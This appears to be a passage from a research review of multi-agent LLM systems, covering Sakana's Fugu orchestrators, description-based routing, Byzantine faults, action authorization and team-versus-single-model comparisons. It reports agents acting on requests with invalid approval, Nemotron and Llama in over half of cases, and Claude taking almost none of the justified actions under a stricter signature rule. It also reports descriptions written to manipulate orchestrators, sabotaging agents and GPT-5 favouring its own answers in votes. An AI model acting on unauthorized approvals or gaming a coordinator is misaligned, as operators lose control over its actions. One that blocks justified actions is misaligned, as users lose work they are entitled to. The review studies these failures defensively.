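A plan written in advance can't account for unexpected results. The researchers therefore trained another version of the orchestrator that can call itself, read the result and either return it or write a new plan. This raised accuracy from 37.8% to 40.0% on BigCodeBench and from 81.3% to 82.3% on GPQA-Diamond, but didn't change it on AIME. GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly on BigCodeBench, and the orchestrator gave more of the work to Claude and Gemini in its second plans.

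### Fugu: orchestration as a product

Both papers came from researchers at Sakana AI, a Japanese company that turned the ideas into a product called Fugu in June 2026. Customers send requests to Fugu as if it were one model. The company's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of Fugu.

The faster one, Fugu, builds on Trinity but drops the roles, so on a single question it is a router. To train it, Sakana ran every model several times on each training question and converted each model's success rate *r* into a target probability proportional to exp(*r*/*τ*), where *τ* sets how strongly the target favours the best model. If three models succeed 90%, 80% and 30% of the time and *τ* is 0.1, the targets are 73%, 27% and 0.2%. Fugu therefore learns that the first two models perform similarly, which a single "best model" label would not show.

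Sakana then trained Fugu on whole coding sessions using an evolutionary method, rewarding it only if it completed the task. Fugu chooses a model again at each turn of a session. On one task, it had GPT-5.5 start merging two versions of a program, then switched to Claude Opus 4.8 when the merge ran into a conflict.

The slower version, Fugu-Ultra, builds on Conductor and writes plans of up to five steps. Its pool included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. While a plan is running, an agent sees what another agent did with its tools only if the access list allows it. Without this restriction, according to the report, the other agents tend to follow the first agent's approach. Agents can see tool use from earlier plans in the same conversation, so they don't have to repeat it.

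Sakana measured its own models' scores and used the other companies' published scores where it could, so some differences may come from the testing software. The table shows six of the eleven benchmarks.

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 |
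| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 |
| MRCRv2 (long documents) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 |

Fugu-Ultra beat all three single models on seven of the eleven tests and tied with the best of them on another. Fugu also beat all three on seven, but on SWE-Bench Pro it scored ten points below Opus 4.8, a model it could have chosen every time. Unless the testing software caused that gap, Fugu was choosing models badly for that category of work.

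In one case from the report, a second agent caught an early mistake. Fugu-Ultra assigned GPT-5.5 to build a server for distributing software packages, and GPT-5.5 ran a check that seemed to show the server was reachable. Fugu-Ultra then assigned Opus 4.8 to look for risks. Opus found that a leftover server process had answered the check, so the result was wrong. With that information, GPT-5.5 finished the job. Unlike the fourth agent in the debt example, Opus could inspect the server directly instead of relying on GPT-5.5's account. Sakana chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such checks succeed.

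On another task, systems ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's average error score was 0.9774, and the best single model's was 0.9781. The standard deviation across Fugu-Ultra's three runs was 0.0019, which is larger than the difference between the two scores, so that difference could easily be luck.

The June scores no longer apply to the current product. Sakana AI keeps changing the pool and retraining its coordinators as new models appear, according to its developer page, *Sakana Fugu*. By early December, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* listed four versions, including a cheaper one, Fugu Max, and one for cybersecurity. The company reports that Fugu Ultra 2.0, whose pool excludes Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of which Sakana designed itself.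 These are again the company's own results. An operator would need to test the version it plans to use on its own tasks, then test again when the pool changes.

### Choosing an agent by its description

Trinity, Conductor and Fugu all learned from results which models to use. Many other systems have no results to learn from, so the orchestrator, itself a language model, reads a written description of what each agent can do and picks the best match. Adding an agent is easy, since its developer only has to write a few sentences describing it.

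However, perhaps nobody has checked whether those sentences are true. *Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that descriptions are often inadequate and don't reliably predict whether an agent can solve a particular problem. A description can match a request because of its style or keywords. For the debt question, an orchestrator might prefer "an expert financial analyst with outstanding accuracy" to "reads tables and footnotes in PDF files", even if only the second agent would find the restated figure.

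Self-promotion in agents' descriptions misleads an orchestrator much as overconfidence misleads a selector. The orchestrator assigns more work to agents that overstate their ability and less to competent agents with modest descriptions. This error has no simple correction because the descriptions include no number to compare with past accuracy.

Some developers may also write descriptions to manipulate the orchestrator. In the tests by Alsheich and colleagues, such attempts succeeded at least 67.3% of the time against a system that read the descriptions. They almost never succeeded against the team's own router, ANTAP, which doesn't read descriptions.

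ANTAP tests each agent on a set of trusted questions before it can receive work. A right answer counts as 1, and a wrong answer or any unauthorised use of a tool counts as −1. ANTAP uses these results to calculate a list of weights for each agent. It then turns the text of each incoming request into a vector, multiplies each number in the vector by the agent's matching weight and adds up the products to get the agent's score. For example, if the vector is (0.8, 0.2), an agent with weights (0.9, −0.5) scores 0.62 and one with weights (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.26, so the first agent gets the request.

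A new agent must be run on the test questions, but the others don't need to be retested. However, the weights cover only behaviour that the test questions bring out, and an agent can change when its developer updates it. ANTAP also predicts success from the request alone, so, like other routers, it probably has difficulty with questions on which the agent that is usually best fails. Its results are strong evidence for ignoring unverified descriptions, but they don't show that it can choose well among honest agents of similar ability.

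### When some agents are faulty

An orchestrator may also have to work with agents that fail or mislead it. Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if a component keeps running but may send wrong or contradictory messages. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. In a Byzantine fault-tolerant system, the components that are not faulty still reach agreement. If messages carry no signatures, the system can guarantee this only when fewer than a third of its components are faulty. A system of seven components can therefore tolerate two faulty ones.

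Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report good results with six of seven agents faulty, a fault rate of 85.7%, in their AAAI conference paper *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They found that language models were more sceptical of wrong messages than traditional agents were. Their method, CP-WBFT, probes the agents' confidence and gives more weight to information from the more confident ones. It remained accurate in maths and safety assessment, and with different patterns of connections between agents.

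This result is compatible with the one-third limit. The traditional guarantee holds whatever a faulty component does, even if the other components can't judge whether a message is true. A language model can check a solution to a maths problem, so one sound agent may recognise that six others are wrong. This worked for the faults Zheng and colleagues tested, but it may not work for others.

Confidence also has to separate sound agents from faulty ones. Suppose six faulty agents give the same wrong answer and one sound agent gives the right one with a confidence of 0.95. Under the log-odds weights used earlier for voting, the right answer wins only if the faulty agents' confidence is below about 0.62 each. At 0.70 each, the wrong answer wins by 5.08 to 2.94. Confidently wrong agents are common enough without sabotage that an operator shouldn't take 85.7% as a safe fault rate. Pappu and colleagues'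 teams coped well with a saboteur, but there was only one, and it argued for an obviously bad ranking.

### Who may approve an action?

A wrong message does more harm when an agent can act on it, for example by making a payment. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) separates three powers that designers can easily confuse: passing on a message, approving an action and carrying it out. Suppose an agent receives the message "the $100 expense claim is approved", but nobody has approved it. The agent that forwarded the message may have no right to approve anything. The payment tool can protect against this by requiring digital signatures from people or services that have that right.

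Zhu and colleagues gave agents requests with invalid proof of approval in 48 simulated tasks. The tool checked the proof before it acted.

| Model | Tried to take the action | Tool allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column occur because the tool is designed to reject every invalid proof. The middle column shows how much the system would depend on the choice of model without that check. An orchestrator that switched a step from GPT-5.4 to Llama to save money could make a rare mistake frequent.

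Signs of authority had mixed effects on how willing agents were to act. In one experiment, Claude chose the action on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the message had authenticated, delegated approval than when it was unsigned. For Nemotron, the increase was 33 to 38 points. The increases for true claims were similar. In another experiment, a verified identity alone made no difference to Claude, which never acted on false claims, or to Llama, which nearly always did. Nemotron's rate of acting on false claims fell from 50% to 0%, but it also acted on true claims much less often. Neither sign of authority made agents better at telling true claims from false ones.

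A signed claim can still be false. An attacker can get a false claim approved by compromising as many signers as the rule requires, whether that is one signer or two out of three. In a test with Llama, false claims never led to an action when too few signers were compromised, and always did when enough were. Zhu and colleagues had excluded Claude and Nemotron from this test after a pilot, partly because of how those models behaved, so the result confirms how the rule works but doesn't show how other models would respond.

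Requiring more signatures can also stop legitimate work. In an earlier experiment with the two-out-of-three rule, Claude took only 0.8% of the justified actions.

In the main experiment, the agent made a second attempt after 257 of the tool's refusals, this time with the correct facts. It chose a safe alternative every time. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining signature checks with an independent check of the facts, though they didn't test this. For the expense claim, the payment tool would look up the approval record itself before paying.

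## Do systems of several models beat the best single model?

Teams of agents have clearly beaten a single agent on some kinds of work and done much worse on others. Many reported gains shrink or disappear when the team is compared with the best single model on the same budget.

### What to compare a team with

Suppose three models score 76%, 66% and 53% when each makes one short attempt. A team of all three scores 78%, but the best model alone scores 81% if it can use as many tokens as the team did.

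| Baseline | Accuracy | Team's apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average member, one attempt | 65% | +13 |
| Best model, one attempt | 76% | +2 |
| Best model, as many tokens as the team | 81% | −3 |

Only the last row shows whether an operator should use the team. If the models have different prices, the comparison should be matched on spending instead of tokens.

A fair comparison also gives the team and the single model the same tools and documents. If the team can make more searches or read more text, its gain may come from the extra information rather than from how it divides the work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) builds on an argument by Ao and others that most published comparisons do not meet this condition.

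Finally, the test questions should be new to both the team and the single model. Suppose a developer tries ten team designs on the same 100 questions, and each design has a true accuracy of 78%. If their results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 84% on average, and the team will seem to beat the single model's 81%.

### Five designs on six kinds of work

The broadest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, in which Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, design and task. They used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

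- In an independent team, agents work without contact and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, agents discuss the task with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents talk to each other.

All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the single agent was a fair baseline. The table shows average success rates for three of the five designs.

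| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Discussion scored highest on office tasks (66.4%) and web research (34.7%), but only about three points above a single agent. The software and command-line tests had just 20 tasks each, so small differences there could be due to chance.

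The gain on financial analysis is far too large to be luck, and it appeared with all three companies' models. One agent could study company filings while another read news about regulation and a third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and often didn't search widely enough. Agents that had no contact with each other still gained about 20 points, and the orchestrator added about eight more, so most of the improvement came from searching in parallel.

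Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, though only the crafting agent had anything useful to do. The team used much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues say the budgets were equal, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. But they also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, with almost the same overall success rate, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. The equal budgets may have been limits that the single agents didn't reach. If so, a shortage of tokens can't explain the teams' losses, but extra tokens may explain part of their gain on financial analysis.

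### Is there a 45% rule?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents is no longer worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes to correct, while coordinating the agents takes just as much work.

The evidence for the specific 45% threshold is weak. It is calculated from two estimates in a statistical formula, and one of them, the effect of the number of agents, could easily be zero. Kim and colleagues call the limit their most robust finding, but the result that passes their strictest check only shows that systems do better on tasks a single agent is good at. Their estimate of how single-agent performance changes the value of adding agents doesn't pass. There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Discussion between agents helped slightly on office tasks, where the single agent already scored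 62.9%, and an orchestrator hurt performance on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored 34.4%.

The full formula has 20 parameters and explains 37.3% of the variation in success rates on held-out results. A version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%. The full formula correctly predicted the best of the five designs in 87% of held-out cases, but these came from the same six benchmarks used to fit it. It predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out of the fitting entirely. An operator with a new kind of task would learn more from a small trial than from the formula.

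### Seventeen times as many errors?

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Single agents failed on about half of the tasks, so no team could fail more than about twice as often. The amplification figures therefore cannot be ratios of team failure rates to single-agent failure rates.

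The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the records, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The larger figures also didn't help predict success once the formula included the other measures of coordination.

There is still some evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. Agents left out facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator and 24.1% when they had no contact with each other. But letting agents also talk to each other caused more misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments. These affected 12.4% of cases in such hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised teams, which had only the orchestrator.

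### Larger and mixed teams

Teams also took more turns than single agents, which averaged 7.2. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams running on Gemini 2.5 Pro improved little beyond five.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports an optimum of about eight agents for building web applications, meaning the team size at which each agent used the fewest tokens. This doesn't show that a team of eight uses the fewest tokens in total or performs best. For example, eight agents using 10,000 tokens each use more in total than four using 15,000 each.

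Kim and colleagues also tried 13 mixed teams on web research. With an orchestrator, these teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, but with discussion they scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. In centralised teams, strong workers helped more than a strong orchestrator. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 directing stronger Claude models, the score was 42%, compared with 32% when every agent was strong. The OpenAI and Google teams didn't benefit from a weaker orchestrator, so the Claude result may be peculiar to those models or to the 100 questions.

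### One chain of thought or several

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They expected the single agent to win because of a theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality. If *C* is everything the single agent can read, *M* is the messages that a team produces from it, and *Y* is the right answer, then

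*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer, such as the footnote in the debt question, but can't add any that wasn't in the original.

The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. A real model can overlook a footnote in a long document and might do better with a short, accurate summary, so the theorem's limit on what a team can gain may not hold for language models.

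The experiments ran Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two tests whose questions require linking several facts. In the planned chain, a planner splits the question into steps, one agent works on each in turn, and a final agent combines the results. In the ensemble, several agents answer the question and a judge picks one answer. The table shows average accuracy.

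| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Planned chain | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent led at every token limit shown except the lowest, which left too little room for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, debate and the ensemble did nearly as well. The results better support the conclusion that teams had no advantage than the conclusion that a single agent is always better.

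Teams used more thinking tokens than single models under the same limit. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed an average of 217 to 286 tokens of thinking when it worked alone and about twice as many in the planned chain. Even with the extra thinking, teams didn't do better on average.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, was a partial exception. On the harder test, with a limit of 5,000, it scored 41.9% alone and 47.0% in a debate. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering, it reached 45.5%, so a better prompt produced most of the gain that debate did.

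The two approaches also solved different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent and the planned chain correctly answered the same 265 of 1,175 questions. The single agent got another 124 right that the chain missed, and the chain got 72 right that the single agent missed. In 23 of those 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer.

Tran and Kiela then replaced part of the text that Qwen3-30B received with random tokens. The single agent stayed ahead when 30% was replaced, but the planned chain was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences, which is closer to ordinary work, reduced the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it.

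### Four strong models and a vote

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined four of the leading models of September 2025. Each agent could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and a new answer restarted the voting. The agent whose answer won then read all the answers and wrote the final version. The tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), following instructions (IFEval) and reasoning about stories (MuSR).

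| Test | Team of all four | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.4% | 84.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 68.2% |
| IFEval | 88.0% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| MuSR | 68.3% | 69.2% | 67.6% | 69.6% | 62.8% |
| Average | 81.2% | 80.5% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 64.9% |

The team beat its average member by 6.6 points but beat GPT-5, the best fixed model, by only 0.7. Its score was not significantly different from the best single model's on any test. Using the best model for each test would have averaged 81.0%, almost exactly the team's score, with one call per question, far fewer than the team used. However, those models were picked with hindsight.

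At least one agent was right on 95.5% of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, but the team still gave a wrong answer on 16 questions that an agent had answered correctly. On five of those 16, two or more agents had been right. On one question about a telescope, only Claude Sonnet 4 worked out that a very bright star would overload the detector, and the other three agents outvoted it.

Agents normally voted without seeing who had written each answer or how the others had voted. When the researchers showed the names, GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%, and its answer won in 40.9% of cases, up from 29.8%. Ties also rose, from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions. Showing the votes so far made agents more likely to follow the first one, and the answer that received it won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. These figures don't measure accuracy, but they are a good reason to hide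 both names and earlier votes when a coordinator needs independent opinions.

### Fourteen ways to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures found in complete records of teams at work, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Experts annotated more than 150 records from five systems without a fixed list of categories, then grouped the problems they found. Three of the experts then separately labelled the same small sets of records. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.24 in the first round and reached 0.88 after they rewrote the category definitions.

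| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring an assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Coordination | 36.9% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning |
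| Checking | 21.3% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly |

The shares come from an analysis of more than 200 records. OpenAI's o1 also labelled records, with a kappa of 0.77 against the experts. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* has more than 1,600 annotated records from seven systems. Labels assigned by a model may be unreliable, because in *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing teams of agents, judge models assigned different detailed causes to the same failures.

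Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take the first two groups, 79% of the total, as failures that don't come from the limits of the underlying models. The catalogue can't show that, because a single agent can also repeat steps, ignore a requirement or drift off the task, and a stronger model might do so less often. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough.

They also tried to repair some of the systems by describing the agents' roles more clearly and changing how the agents were organised. This improved ChatDev, a simulated software company, by up to 15.6%. ChatDev had solved a third of its programming tasks, so even if the gain was in percentage points, it would still have failed about half of them.

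Some failures begin with the coordinator. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures to their source, found that in hand-built systems the decisive mistake usually came early, when the orchestrator planned the task and assigned the work. In a system that assembled its own team for each task, mistakes arose at many more points. Pitre and colleagues examined discussions that failed mostly because agents didn't recover from mistakes, but those agents were answering questions together and didn't depend on an orchestrator's plan in the same way.

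### Where the figure of 41% to 87% comes from

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that systems of several agents "fail in production at rates between 41% and 87%", and credit this to Cemri and colleagues. The original figures come from six open-source systems on benchmarks, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3:

| System | Test | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | OlympiadBench (maths) | 41.0% |
| MetaGPT | ProgramDev (writing programs) | 60.0% |
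| Magentic-One | GAIA (assistant tasks) | 62.0% |
| ChatDev | ProgramDev (writing programs) | 66.7% |
| HyperAgent | SWE-Bench Lite (repairing software) | 74.7% |
| AppWorld | Test-C (tasks across several apps) | 86.7% |

None of these figures come from commercial use. Cemri and colleagues warn that the rates aren't comparable, because most of the systems were given different tests. The figures also have no single-agent baseline, so a system that fails 75% of hard software repairs might still do better than its underlying model alone. The range shows that these early systems were unreliable, but not that using several agents was the cause.

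### What separates gains from losses

In Kim and colleagues' results, the structure of the task mattered most. Teams did better than a single agent when agents could collect different information at the same time, and worse when each step depended on the one before. Even a task that divides neatly may be too small to be worth dividing. For example, one agent can read a few pages about a company's debt and revenue in a single pass, and splitting the work adds a chance that a footnote gets lost.

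The models in the pool should also be close in ability but good at different things. On the hardest test that Pappu and colleagues used, GPT-5 was about twice as accurate as its teammates, and the team did no better than GPT-5 alone. Tian and colleagues combined three models of similar strength on GPQA-Diamond and still got only three more questions right. Similar average scores are not enough if the models miss the same questions or the coordinator can't tell which model is right.

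A coordinator can use an external check, such as the tests in Josef Chen's programming experiment, to make that choice. But a single agent can also run tests and use them to correct its own program. In the software-repair tasks of Kim and colleagues, every design could run tests, and every kind of team did slightly worse than the single agent. A check gives a team an advantage only if the team produces right answers that the best model wouldn't find in the same number of attempts.

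*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, similarly concludes that adding structure around a model doesn't reliably make it more dependable. Only two of the 27 papers were mainly about coordination between agents, so the review adds little independent evidence on teams.

### Results with the models of 2026

The largest effects (the gain on financial analysis and the loss in Minecraft) come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues also tested their formula on newer models, but only on web research, where teams had made little difference. Its predictions of the teams' success rates were off by an average of 6.1 points, more than the gain from the best design on that task.

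Tran and Kiela repeated part of their comparison on several generations of Gemini with no limit on thinking. The single agent and the planned chain both improved with each generation after Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. Tran and Kiela didn't include debate in these tests, though it had been the best team design with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They compared five ways of coordinating agents, keeping the model, tools and prompt template the same but letting total spending vary. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between any two. Web search was turned off, so the agents had no new information to collect in parallel, which made the kind of gain seen in financial analysis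 less likely.

The best positive evidence from 2026 is Sakana AI's own comparison, in which Fugu-Ultra beat the best single models on most benchmarks. This shows that a trained orchestrator can still get better results from strong models. But because the company compared finished systems without matching the number of tokens, the comparison doesn't show whether the best of those models would have done as well with the same number of tokens.
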